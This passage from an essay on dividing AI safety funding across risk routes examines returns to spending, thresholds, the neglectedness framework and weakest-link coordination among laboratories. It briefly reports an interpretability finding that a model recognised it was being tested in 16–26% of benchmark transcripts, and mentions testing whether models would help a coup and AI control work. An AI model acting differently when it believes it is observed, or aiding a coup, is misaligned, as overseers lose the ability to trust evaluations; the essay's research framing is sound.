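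Following the signals would therefore tend to send money to the routes with the most activity, which aren't necessarily the most dangerous. Funders can correct for this by paying people to test the routes with less activity. Testers could check whether models would obey orders to help with a coup, or run exercises with officials to see who would notice a coup attempt and who could stop it. These tests cost little compared with most safety programmes, so they can be worth funding even if they aren't very accurate. Until the results come in, it is better to spread the rest of the budget across routes or spend it on broad measures than to commit it to a guess about which route is the bottleneck, especially where returns diminish.

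## Can increasing returns justify concentrating on one area?

When nobody knows which route is the bottleneck, diminishing returns are the best reason to split a budget, because half the budget buys more than half the improvement that the whole budget would buy on the same route. If returns increase at first, half the budget may buy almost nothing on any route, and splitting could waste all of it. A funder would then have a reason to concentrate even if every route were equally dangerous.

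### Why the first money may achieve little

Fixed costs are the simplest reason for increasing returns. Suppose a laboratory needs £2 million a year for computers and engineers before it can run any experiments, and each further million pays for ten experiments. It can run ten with £3 million and twenty with £4 million, so a third more money doubles the output. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers as examples of expensive facilities that many scientists share. It also mentions critical mass, the idea that a group below a certain size has too few people for their exchanges to lead to anything new.

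Tools can have the same effect on a whole research area. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field's grants and papers up to June 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024. Gemma Scope is an open set of sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Researchers who use it don't have to pay to train their own, so their grants can fund more research. But the next funder may not have to pay an area's fixed costs, because somebody else may already have paid them.

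Research that informs a decision can have increasing returns for a different reason. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of information is zero when the decision-maker has none. Chade and Schlee (2000) explain in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* that, unless the information is useless, its marginal value must therefore rise over some range.

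The earlier example of a funder who doesn't know whether misuse or misalignment is the weak route shows how this happens. Under the product rule, with even odds and constant returns, the funder's best choice without a study is an even split. If a study names the right route with probability q, following it as far as its accuracy justifies raises overall survival by

0.36 × (q − 0.5)²

for values of q up to two-thirds, leaving aside the cost of the study. Going from 50% to 55% accuracy adds 0.09 percentage points to survival, going from 55% to 60% adds 0.27, and going from 60% to 65% adds 0.45. A slightly better guess justifies only a slightly different division of the money, so the benefit is roughly one small number multiplied by another.

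Information can also be worthless because it is too weak to change a decision. Suppose the weakest-link rule holds and a funder is already 70% sure that misuse is the weak route. A study that is right 65% of the time can't change the funder's choice, whichever route it names. Once the study's accuracy exceeds 70%, each extra percentage point adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of survival. *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions* shows that returns can increase repeatedly, at each point where further information changes the action.

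A test for hidden goals that is barely better than chance may therefore do nothing for safety, because no developer would hold back a model because of its results. But this argument applies only to research that helps by informing decisions. It doesn't apply to an alignment technique that makes models slightly safer, which helps as soon as somebody uses it.

Even for information, the result depends on how the amount is measured. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that one natural measure gives diminishing returns throughout, while another almost never does. For funders, the relevant measure is money, and each gain in accuracy costs more than the last. If a study keeps collecting the same kind of weak evidence, its accuracy above 50% at first grows roughly with the square root of the spending. The square in the formula then cancels the square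 root, so each pound spent on the study is worth as much as the last.

### Two routes with thresholds

Increasing returns on a route favor concentrating money on it, which conflicts with the complementarity between routes. Suppose there are two routes, each with a survival probability that stays at 0.2 until the route has received 100 units of money and then jumps to 0.8.

| Spent on each route | Product rule | Weakest-link rule |
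|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 100 and 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Under the product rule, the first 100 adds 12 percentage points if the funder spends it all on one route and nothing if the funder splits it. The second 100 adds 48 points, four times as much, because the first route is now fairly safe. Under the weakest-link rule, the first 100 adds nothing either way, and the second adds 60 points. A funder who has only 100, and expects nobody else to contribute, should therefore spend it all on one route under the product rule and on a different cause under the weakest-link rule.

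The order of funding also matters under the product rule. Suppose 50 arrives each year for four years. If the funder finishes one route before starting the other, overall survival is 0.16 after two years and 0.64 after four. If the funder splits the money evenly each year, survival stays at 0.04 until the end of the fourth year, when it also reaches 0.64. If dangerous systems arrive during the third year, finishing one route first gives four times the chance of survival. With thresholds of 50 and 150, the funder should start with the cheaper route, which raises survival to 0.16 after one year instead of three. Under the weakest-link rule, the order makes no difference because survival stays at 0.2 until both routes are finished.

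Thresholds are therefore a reason to fund the routes one at a time, but not to leave any out permanently, because stopping after the first would give up the larger gain.

With several funders, each can specialise while the field stays balanced. Whether they need to depends on what the threshold applies to. It may apply to the whole route, as when a shared tool costs 100 and anyone can contribute, or to each team, as when a laboratory can't work on less than 100. The next table shows overall survival under the product rule when two funders have 100 each and pay for separate teams.

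| What the two funders do | Threshold for the route | Threshold for each team |
|---|---|---|
| Both split evenly | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Each takes a different route | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Both take the same route | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Taking different routes is the best plan in both columns, but the funders have to avoid picking the same route. In *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, Madsen and Aagaard (2020) found that Danish funders gave most of their money to a small elite of researchers and a few topics. They think this is probably partly because the funders' priorities overlapped and they didn't coordinate.

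Real research areas rarely jump from one level to another, and mildly increasing returns aren't enough to justify concentration, because the complementarity between the routes outweighs them. Suppose spending the whole budget on either route would raise it from 0.2 to 0.8. Under the product rule, concentrating gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. An even split does better if it raises each route above 0.4, since 0.4 × 0.4 is also 0.16. Going from 0.2 to 0.4 is a third of the full improvement, so the funder should split if half the money would buy more than that.

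When the risks are small, complementarity is weaker and splitting has to meet a stricter test. If spending the whole budget on one route would raise it from 0.90 to 0.95, splitting is better only if half the budget buys at least 49% of that improvement. Under the weakest-link rule, an even split between two equally weak routes is never worse than concentrating on one, however steeply returns rise.

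### The case that returns diminish from the start

A sensible funder supports the most promising people and projects first, so later grants go to less promising ones. Funders may also not have to pay the fixed costs, because AI safety researchers can use models that companies have already built, methods from the rest of machine learning and tools such as Gemma Scope. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts a record 24 new organisations in 2024 and describes a wave of specialist groups of one to five people. Their founders evidently thought a small team could do useful work.

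Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019) report another argument in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, which treats each grant as an experiment. More grants give more chances of a breakthrough, whereas a few large grants commit the funder to guesses about which projects are best. This argument is strongest when reviewers can't reliably tell good proposals from bad ones.

Even if thresholds exist, a funder who doesn't know where they are may do better to ignore them. Suppose each route's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200. The route's expected survival probability then rises linearly with spending, up to 200. Putting 100 on one route raises its expected survival probability to 0.5, for an overall survival probability of 0.10. Putting 50 on each raises both to 0.35, for an overall probability of 0.12 if the thresholds are independent. But if the funder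 knows that both thresholds are between 80 and 120, splitting the money achieves nothing, while concentrating it still gives 0.10. Concentrating therefore makes sense only if the funder has some confidence that half the money would be too little for either route.

### What studies of research grants have found

Aagaard and colleagues screened 3,567 articles and reviewed 92, of which 19 measured how grant size relates to scientific performance. In 17 of the 19, larger grants went with worse performance, made no visible difference, or helped less and less above a certain size. The other two found that larger grants went with better performance, but didn't check whether the benefit shrank as grants grew.

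The funding level at which returns fall varies widely. At one American medical research institute, funding beyond about $250,000 to $300,000 per laboratory brought only modest improvements, and output fell above about $750,000. At another, returns diminished only for grants above about $4.5 million. In South Africa, each extra publication from holders of prestigious research chairs cost 22 times as much as one from comparable researchers without chairs.

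In their review, Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large, though the money needed for critical mass "may not necessarily be very high". Several studies favour teams of about five to eight people. Most of the evidence comes from North America and from biomedicine, and nearly all of it measures performance by publications and citations.

Later work mostly points the same way. *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* (Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino, 2023) analysed more than 180,000 Japanese grants in medicine and the life sciences, counting how often the grant-holders' papers used keywords that were just becoming popular. Researchers with larger grants used these keywords more, but grants of less than 5 million yen (about $35,000 in 2023) produced the most uses per yen. However, the study counted everything the lead researcher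 published in the six years after the grant began, including papers that other money may have paid for. This makes small grants look better than they are, because a small grant to someone who would have written ten papers anyway is credited with all ten. The study also left out papers by other researchers on the same grant, which probably makes large grants look worse, since they tend to support more people.

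Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) ask instead whether the right researchers have the money in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*. In a survey, professors at about 150 American institutions said how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The paper uses their answers to estimate how productive they believed themselves to be. By these estimates, researchers at the 90th percentile of a major field were about 52 times as productive as those at the 10th. Reallocating the same funding and duties within each field could raise total output by 130–160%, while leaving the funding about as unequal as before.

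Bertolotti and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds because they come from hypothetical choices and researchers' opinions of themselves. Their model also assumes constant returns for each researcher, so it can't test whether returns rise or fall. But if the figures are even partly right, choosing the right people matters more than choosing between a few large grants and many small ones. Choosing them is hard, because the researchers' observable characteristics explained very little of who had too much or too little money. A funder who specialises in one area might get better at choosing people, which is a reason to specialise even without thresholds.

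Nearly all of this evidence is about grants to individuals and teams, but a funder of AI safety also needs to know how returns change for a whole area. Returns can diminish within every team and still increase for the area, because teams can share tools, check each other's results and train each other's staff. A funder could therefore concentrate on one area and still spread the money across many teams.

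The evidence for larger units is mixed. Studies of whole universities and institutes have found economies of scale more often than diseconomies, but Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?* (2018) quotes a study of American medical research in which better-funded institutions produced less per dollar. *Below the Surface* (2026) reports that across science, research effort is rising substantially while research productivity is falling sharply, for example in computer chips, where components are approaching the size of atoms. AI safety is much younger, and its easiest discoveries may still be ahead.

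### Are returns rising in any area of AI safety?

Research on AI safety has grown quickly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 safety papers at major AI and ethics conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. *Brainrot* (2026) finds more than 2,000 in 2025, but its count includes topics such as hate speech. Papers on malicious actors are the third most common kind in that count, well behind the top two.

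The next table gives counts from *A genealogy of AI safety*, which searched the main online archive of AI papers by keyword. The last column covers RLHF and similar methods of training models on people's preferences.

| Year | All AI safety | Interpretability | RLHF and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | 69 | 25 |
| 2022 | 427 | 81 | 43 |
| 2023 | 890 | 125 | 275 |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 257 | 1,010 |
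| 2025 | 3,813 | 657 | 1,777 |

The number of people has grown much more slowly. In 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical research at AI safety organisations, up from about 300 in 2022, and about 500 worked on governance and other non-technical subjects, up from about 100. Of the technical staff, roughly 120 were at groups devoted mainly to interpretability, 100 at groups that test models for dangerous behavior, and a dozen at groups working on AI control, which aims to keep models from doing harm even if they are misaligned. These figures are rough because they leave out many university researchers and put each organisation under a single heading.

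Between 2022 and 2025 the number of papers rose ninefold while the technical staff only doubled. Most of the papers come from people outside the organisations whose staff were counted, so the difference is not good evidence of increasing returns. Comparing papers with grants is also misleading, because companies, universities and general grants must have paid for most of the work. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds only $1.04 million in grants specifically for interpretability, which is less than $900 for each of the 1,189 papers in the table. One interpretability company, Goodfire, has raised $50 million from investors.

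Papers are also a poor measure of safety. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* collects nearly 4,000 papers with the help of an AI model and judges most of them "not substantive". This is the opinion of one former financial trader new to the field, but if it is right, the value of the research has grown much less than the number of papers. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, the average safety paper has 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI papers in general, but an average over existing papers doesn't show a funder what the next one will add.

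Interpretability is the best candidate for increasing returns. The number of interpretability papers grew by 17% in 2022, 54% in 2023, 106% in 2024 and 156% in 2025, with the largest jump following the release of Gemma Scope. The work has also become useful in practice. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. In 16–26% of benchmark transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model recognised it was being tested, compared with under 1% of real conversations. This pattern could mean that interpretability has passed a threshold, but it could also mean that the area has become fashionable, or that it made steady progress for years before anyone used it.

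RLHF grew even faster, but mainly because companies adopted it as the standard way to train commercial models, so its growth is weak evidence about returns to safety funding. Research on testing models received about $97 million in grants, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025, which is too recent to judge the returns. No area shows clearly falling returns either, though a decline in the value of new work would be hard to see in these figures.

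The evidence for a minimum size is therefore better for teams than for whole areas, and the minimum seems to be small. A funder can look for larger thresholds by asking applicants what they would deliver with half the money. If they would deliver less than a third of the benefit, and the routes are as dangerous as in the example, it is better to fund one project fully than to half-fund two. Applicants have an incentive to say that half would be useless, so the funder should compare their answers with what similar teams have achieved on smaller budgets.

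## Does neglect still show where extra money does most good?

Funders rarely know how much an extra grant would achieve in an area, but they can usually find out roughly how much money the area already gets. Many use this as a guide, on the theory that an extra dollar does the most good where little has been spent. That theory treats each problem separately, so it needs correcting for AI routes, where the value of a dollar spent on one route also depends on the state of the others.

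### Three ratios

The theory belongs to the *importance, tractability and neglectedness framework*. According to the forum article *ITN framework*, Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell, and Cotton-Barratt wrote a mathematical version in late 2014. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from an organisation that gives career advice, the good done by an extra dollar is the product of three ratios:

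- importance = good done / percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

When a problem's scale, tractability and neglectedness are multiplied together, the percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Suppose solving a problem completely would save a million lives, people already spend $10 million a year on it, and 10% more money would solve 1% of it. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase, so it would solve 1% of the problem and save 10,000 lives.

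The same $1 million is only a 1% increase for a problem that already gets $100 million. Neglect is therefore a good sign if a given percentage increase solves about as much of one problem as of another. Under *logarithmic returns*, each doubling of the money solves the same share of a problem. If going from $10 million to $20 million solves 5% of it, so does going from $100 million to $200 million. An extra dollar therefore does a tenth as much good at $100 million as at $10 million. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely follow this pattern, because people take the best opportunities first. For example, vaccinating children is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pay for so much of it that it is less likely to be a top opportunity for a new donor.

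Logarithmic returns also limit how much tractability can vary. Lizka (2025), in *ITN 201*, summarises the argument that if a problem is ten times less tractable than a normal one, spending on it would have to double ten times, to about a thousand times its original level, to make the progress that one doubling makes on the normal problem. Few solvable problems are that intractable, so a common rule of thumb is that tractability varies by no more than a factor of a hundred across most problems. Spending varies far more. According to 80,000 Hours, people spend about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on ending factory farming, a ratio of more than 3,000 to one. In comparisons like that, neglect can easily outweigh the other two factors.

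*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* (sbehmer, 2018) points out that diminishing returns alone don't guarantee that extra money does more good in the more neglected area. Suppose doubling the money solves 1% of a problem that gets $10 million, and 20% of an equally important one that gets $100 million. If returns are logarithmic in both, an extra $1 million solves about 0.14% of the first problem and 0.29% of the second.

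*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) defends the framework on the grounds that its formula is just the chain rule from calculus and holds for returns of any shape. That is correct, but it doesn't justify judging a cause by neglect alone, because the value of extra money still depends on the shape of the returns. *A cause can be too neglected* (2020) warns that start-up costs can make the first money nearly useless.

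### The importance of a route changes

If route A has a survival probability of 0.2 and route B has one of 0.95, overall survival under the product rule is 0.19. Closing B would raise it to 0.20, a gain of one percentage point. Closing A first would raise overall survival to 0.95, and closing B would then add five points.

Spending on B hasn't changed, and a dollar still buys as much progress there, so B's neglectedness and tractability are the same as before, but its importance is five times as high. Under the product rule, a route's importance is its remaining risk multiplied by the chance of surviving all the other routes. For A this is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 points, and closing B would raise it only to 80.

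Most people who use the framework score a problem's importance once, based on its size. 80,000 Hours says the score should ideally include the benefits of solving that problem for other problems, but the dependence here is the reverse, because the value of solving B depends on progress on A.

How much this matters depends on the size of the risks. *A Critique of The Precipice* describes how Ord uses the framework in *The Precipice* to choose among existential risks. His risk estimates are low enough that a fixed importance score does little harm. But a funder who puts A at 0.2 could misjudge B by a factor of five.

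Even that is a modest error by the framework's own standards. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean ten times as much, so a fivefold error is about 1.4 points, and it treats a difference of three points or less between two problems as more like a close call. Under the weakest-link rule the error is unlimited. B's importance is zero until A passes 0.95, so the product is zero up to that point, however neglected B is.

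*Against neglectedness* (Arepo, 2017) describes a similar difficulty within a single problem. Some problems, such as wiping out an infectious disease, yield little until the work is finished. AI safety as a whole is partly like this. If the chance of surviving each of three routes to catastrophe is 20%, closing them one at a time raises overall survival from 0.8% to 4%, then 20%, then 100%. Closing the first adds about three percentage points and the last adds 80, so judging the field by its first success would badly undervalue it.

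Arepo concludes that diminishing returns hardly matter for such problems, because every contribution is necessary and therefore worth the same. This is true only if somebody eventually finishes the job. A funder who expects the other routes to stay open can't count on a share of those last 80 points.

### Little money, poor protection and bottlenecks

People may call a route neglected because it gets little money, because it is poorly guarded, or because it is the bottleneck. A route can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. The next table adds a third route, C, and uses invented figures with logarithmic returns. The last three columns are in percentage points.

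| Route | Money per year | Survival probability | Doubling the money adds | $1m more adds to the route | To overall survival, product rule | To overall survival, weakest-link rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200m | 0.20 | 10 points | 0.07 | 0.034 | 0.07 |
| B | $5m | 0.95 | 1 point | 0.26 | 0.026 | 0 |
| C | $20m | 0.50 | 5 points | 0.35 | 0.067 | 0 |

B gets the least money, but it is well guarded. A gets the most and is still the bottleneck. C is poorly guarded but isn't the bottleneck. Under the product rule, C is the best place for the next million, because raising C by a point does less good than raising A by a point but costs much less.

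A funder who treated the importance of each route as fixed, and looked only at how far $1 million would reduce the risk on that route, would rank the routes C, B, A. The correct order under the product rule is C, A, B, so the funder would get the first choice right but reverse the other two. A funder who picked the route with the least money would choose the worst of the three.

### Why neglect might reveal a bottleneck

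80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons. It thinks this happens often, mainly because people don't value those who would benefit. Its main example is future generations. It argues that if you care about something ten times as much as the average person does, you should expect working on it to have about ten times as much impact by your own standards.

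This is a good argument for funding AI safety over causes that mostly help people alive today. It doesn't help much in choosing between AI routes, because extinction through misuse and extinction through misalignment would deprive the same future people of their lives. For that choice, the bad reasons for neglect have to affect some routes more than others.

Fashion and measurability plausibly influence which areas get funded. RLHF attracted much work because companies wanted better products. Testers can measure how often a model helps a would-be poisoner, but not how well a government would resist a coup. Money tends to go to work with results that can be reported, so routes to harm without such results may be both underfunded and dangerous. An unstudied area may also be easier than it looks, and the first project there will help show whether it is.

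Animal charities provide some evidence that fashion affects which causes get attention. Of 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list, Arepo found four that seemed to focus on factory farming, which many people who compare causes consider the most important part of the field. Arepo argues from this against relying on neglect, because a crowded field may still contain excellent opportunities if earlier donors didn't take the best ones first. Neglect could still be a useful guide within a field, though, since factory farming is a neglected part of a field that isn't especially neglected as a whole.

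In the experiments on dividing $100 million, participants gave too little to the most dangerous route, but that route still got more than any other in the division that the fitted model predicted. A later funder looking for the smallest budget would have chosen the safest route, which should have received nothing. The case for neglect therefore depends on the gap between what a route gets and what it ought to get. *Everything is neglected* adds that nearly every cause gets less than it ought to, so the useful comparison is with the realistic alternatives.

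### Why it might not

A route may get little money because it needs little, as with B, or because nobody knows what to do with more. 80,000 Hours gives ageing as an example of the second. Ageing causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, yet few institutes study how to prevent it, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. The framework can account for such cases through a low tractability score, if whoever sets the score knows why the problem is neglected.

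A problem that looks neglected may also be getting money under another name. Much of the progress against ageing probably comes from ordinary biomedical research. In AI, the earlier counts of staff at safety organisations leave out the engineers at other companies who make models more reliable. Lizka warns that people often define a problem broadly when they judge its importance and narrowly when they add up the spending, which makes the problem look both huge and neglected. For example, someone might count every cyberattack and engineered pandemic as part of AI misuse, but count only the grants with "AI misuse" in the title.

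Broad definitions can mislead even when the spending figures are right. Lizka imagines a plan to vaccinate 100 people. Redefining the problem to include another 100,000 people in a war zone raises its importance about a thousandfold. If the evaluator assumes that tractability falls by at most a factor of a hundred, the plan looks at least ten times better, though the money would still go to the original 100 people. An evaluator could easily stretch "failures of governance" in the same way, by including lasting rivalry between great powers. The problem would then be much more important, but the grant might still pay for two people to draft a bill.

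There may also be a limit to what one kind of work can achieve. Lizka doubts that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk of rogue AI agents making the Earth uninhabitable close to zero. If such research could raise A from 0.2 to 0.6 at most, its importance would be 38 points instead of 76.

Wiblin (2016), who defends the framework, warns in *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* that it can count the same fact repeatedly. A neglected problem scores well on neglectedness, then on importance because it is still serious, and then on tractability because nobody has tried the best approaches. He suggests rating each factor while holding the others constant, for instance by asking how important a cause would be if nobody were working on it. A commenter objects that splitting one estimate into three and recombining them loses information.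 The objection is fair when the evaluator already has a decent overall estimate, but often people can judge only the separate factors.

Money and people can also be scarce at different times. A comment on Arepo's essay proposes measuring effective resources as the square root of funding times talent. If funding quadruples while the number of researchers stays the same, effective resources double, and so does the amount one more researcher adds. With logarithmic returns, each additional unit of effective resources is then worth half as much, so the extra researcher is worth exactly as much as before. Under 80,000 Hours' scoring rule, the problem would score lower for being more crowded if money were already the larger input, which could discourage someone considering working on it.

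### Neglected solutions and direct estimates

In *Evaluation Frameworks*, Dickens (2016) objected that the framework assesses problems, while donors usually fund solutions. He thinks its three factors are a proxy for the marginal impact of a donation, and that people should estimate that impact directly once they know enough. To do this, he looks at what a project has achieved so far and how strong the evidence is, then looks for reasons why new donations might do more or less good than past ones. He used this method to choose a fundraising charity for his own donation.

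In a reply, 80,000 Hours accepts this for established projects with good data, but says funders of new areas need to look more at the area and the team. Organisations change what they do, so a donor who backs one in a promising area will probably benefit from its next project too. Donors who stay in one area also build up knowledge of it, instead of starting again with each unrelated project.

AI safety mostly falls at the new end of that range. A DNA-screening programme may have a record of the suspicious orders it stopped, but nobody has a record of catastrophes prevented. Even with direct estimates, the value of work on one route still depends on the others. If the programme works on route B, the same number of stopped orders is worth five times as much after somebody closes route A, so its past impact is a poor guide to its future impact whenever the other routes have changed.

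Linsefors (2023) argues in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* that neglect should be judged for each solution. For example, people spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, but only a small fraction of that on surviving a nuclear winter, such as by finding foods that don't need sunlight. This resilience layer is neglected even though the problem is well funded, and it is worth having because few people think the chance that prevention fails is negligible.

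Another of Linsefors's examples shows how easily such judgements go wrong. She describes preserving rainforests as a neglected answer to climate change, but a commenter replies that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions. Another commenter suspects that a neglected solution to a popular problem is more likely to be neglected for a good reason, because many people have had the chance to try it.

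A defender of the framework adds that problems are just clusters of solutions that need similar knowledge and contacts. Someone planning a career can aim to work on one problem for 20 years, though the best solution may change several times in that period. On this view, a great solution to a second-tier problem can still beat an average solution to a top one. A funder spending money this year has less need for the broad grouping and more reason to compare particular projects on different routes.

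### A corrected procedure

A funder can keep the useful part of the framework and correct for the other routes in five steps.

1. Define each route by the work the grant could actually support. Use that definition both for the danger and for existing spending, including work that people do under other names.
2. Find out why the route gets the money it does. If the work is unfashionable or hard to measure, neglect is encouraging. If the danger is small or nobody has a workable plan, it isn't.
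3. Estimate how many percentage points the grant would add to the route's own survival probability. Existing spending is evidence for this step only. A project's record, or an applicant's account of what half the money would achieve, is better evidence where it exists.
4. Multiply the result by the chance of surviving all the other routes. Under the weakest-link rule, count it only if the route is the bottleneck, and only up to the level of the next-weakest route.
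5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each way the other routes might plausibly develop before the danger arrives, and average the answers.

The effect of extra money should be calculated for each scenario first and averaged afterwards. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* concedes that the three factors aren't independent, so multiplying their averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose misalignment is equally likely to be a hard problem or an easy one. If it's hard, it poses 80 points of risk, and doubling the money removes 1% of that. If it's easy, it poses 20 points, and doubling the money removes 10%. The doubling therefore removes either 0.8 points or 2 points, an average of 1.4. Multiplying the average risk by the average percentage gives 2.75, nearly twice as much.

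The same mistake can hide the value of closing B. If there is an even chance that somebody will close A in time, closing B is worth either one point or five under the product rule, for an average of three. Under the weakest-link rule, it is worth either nothing or five points, for an average of 2.5. Putting A's average survival probability of 0.6 into the weakest-link rule would instead give zero.

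With the figures in the table, C is the best choice under the product rule. But a grant to C is wasted if somebody else is going to close that route anyway, and each point on A is then twice as valuable. If the chance of this is above about 32%, the funder should choose A. A funder who is unsure which rule applies should also choose A if they give the weakest-link rule more than about 31% of the weight. B, which gets the least money, is never the best choice in either calculation.

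## Who supplies a weakest-link good when each party controls one link?

A foundation can move its money from one route to another, but a laboratory or a country controls only its own precautions. Getting enough safety for the world therefore depends on whether each party has a reason to do its part. In theory, the weakest-link rule should discourage free-riding, since no party can count on another to make up for its lapses. In experiments, pairs who play together repeatedly mostly behave as the theory predicts, but large groups who can't talk to each other do badly.

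### Two laboratories

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models two parties whose efforts determine whether a shared system works. Party i values a working system at vᵢ and pays cᵢ for each unit of its effort xᵢ. If F is the level of effort that counts, and P(F) is the chance that the system works, the party's expected payoff is

P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ

Under the sum rule, F is x₁ + x₂, and under the weakest-link rule, F is the smaller of x₁ and x₂. Each extra unit of F raises P by less than the one before.

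For example, suppose P(F) = F/(1 + F), so that one unit gives a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe, two units 67% and three units 75%. Two laboratories, A and B, each pay 1 per unit of effort. A values avoiding catastrophe at 9 and B at 16. At the margin, F is worth v/(1 + F)² per unit to a laboratory that values avoiding catastrophe at v, so A is willing to pay for more until F reaches 2, and B until F reaches 3.

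Suppose the sum rule applies and each laboratory starts at 1.5. A wants a total below 3, so it cuts back. B still wants a total of 3 and makes up the difference, which lets A cut back again. They stop when A does nothing and B does everything. Varian shows that, in general, the party with the highest ratio of value to cost does all the work and the others free-ride. That party may not be the one with the lowest cost. If B valued safety at 32 but had a cost of 2 per unit, its ratio would still be 16 and it would still do all the work, although A could do it at half the cost.

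Under the weakest-link rule, A can't cut back without lowering the level for both. If B's effort is 1, A's best reply is also 1, because a lower effort would lose more than it saved and a higher one wouldn't raise the level. Any equal pair of efforts from 0 to 2 is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither laboratory can gain by changing its effort alone. Above 2, A reduces its effort and B then does the same. The party with the lower ratio sets the highest level the two can sustain.

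| Rule | A's effort | B's effort | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Chance under the best joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 3 | 75% | 80% |
| Weakest link (best equilibrium) | 2 | 2 | 67% | 72% |

The joint plan that maximizes the sum of the two payoffs achieves less under the weakest-link rule because both laboratories have to pay for every improvement.

The weakest-link row assumes that the laboratories reach the best of their many equilibria. Varian thinks this is the natural outcome, since both laboratories prefer it. At 2 units each, A's payoff is 4 and B's is 8.7, compared with 3.5 and 7 at 1 unit each, and 0 for both at 0 units. But if each expects the other to do nothing, its best reply is to do nothing too.

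### Similar parties and the order of moves

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, concluded that voluntary effort tends to fall short of the ideal by much less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule. The clearest case is when the parties are identical. If both laboratories value safety at 16, they can sustain 3 units each, which is also the best joint plan. Raising the level by one unit takes one unit of effort from each laboratory and benefits both equally, so they agree on which increases are worthwhile. Under the sum rule, a laboratory that adds a unit supplies all of the extra effort but gets only half the benefit. The two would then supply a 75% chance of avoiding catastrophe, although 82% would be best for them jointly.

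With only two laboratories as unequal as those in the table, the shortfall is about five percentage points under either rule, so the weakest-link rule has no advantage. The advantage returns with more parties. With five laboratories like A and five like B, the shortfall grows to 16 points under the sum rule but stays at five under the weakest-link rule.

Hirshleifer also used the result to explain why people often behave unselfishly in disasters. When a community's survival may depend on everybody doing their duty, each person is in something like the position of an islander with a dyke.

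Adding parties still increases the risk if they differ, because each newcomer can lower the minimum but not raise it. Suppose a laboratory is equally likely to have a ratio of 4, 9 or 16. A ratio of 4 sustains only one unit of effort and a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With two laboratories, there is a 56% chance that at least one has a ratio of 4, and with ten the chance is 98%. Under the sum rule, newcomers can only help, because the most motivated party determines the outcome.

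Having one party commit first can reduce safety under the sum rule but increase it under the weakest-link rule. If B commits first under the sum rule, it can do nothing and leave A to supply 2 units. This gives B a payoff of 10.7, compared with 9 if it supplies 3 units itself, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 75% to 67%. Under the weakest-link rule, whoever goes first chooses 2, knowing that the other will match it, so they avoid the worse equilibria. A public commitment by one developer is therefore useful if safety is a weakest-link good, but if efforts add up, it can lead others to free-ride or let that developer free-ride on them.

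Courts could raise the level. Suppose the law made A pay for B's losses after any accident, however careful A had been. B would then be fully insured and would do nothing. Under the sum rule this could be harmless, because A could do all the work, but under the weakest-link rule it would bring the level to zero. Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule, which makes a party pay only if its care fell below a stated standard. In the example the standard would be about 2.5 units each, and it would also give both laboratories the same equilibrium to aim for out of the many possible. A negligence rule can work for a large hacking incident, but it can't deter a catastrophe that would leave no court to hear the case.

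### What people do in experiments

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1987) reports an early test in which people played games with all three rules. The results strongly confirmed the theory when players moved in turn, but players who moved at the same time got only part of the way to the ideal.

The best-known experiments are by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. According to Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking. In dollars, each player earned

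0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while another chose 1 earned $0.10. After each round, the players learned the lowest effort anyone had chosen.

The players' first choices varied widely but fell quickly, and within ten rounds 72% were choosing 1. The researchers then made effort free, and 96% were choosing 7 by the fifth round. When effort cost money again, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds. The players evidently understood the game, but their recent success together wasn't enough to keep their choices high.

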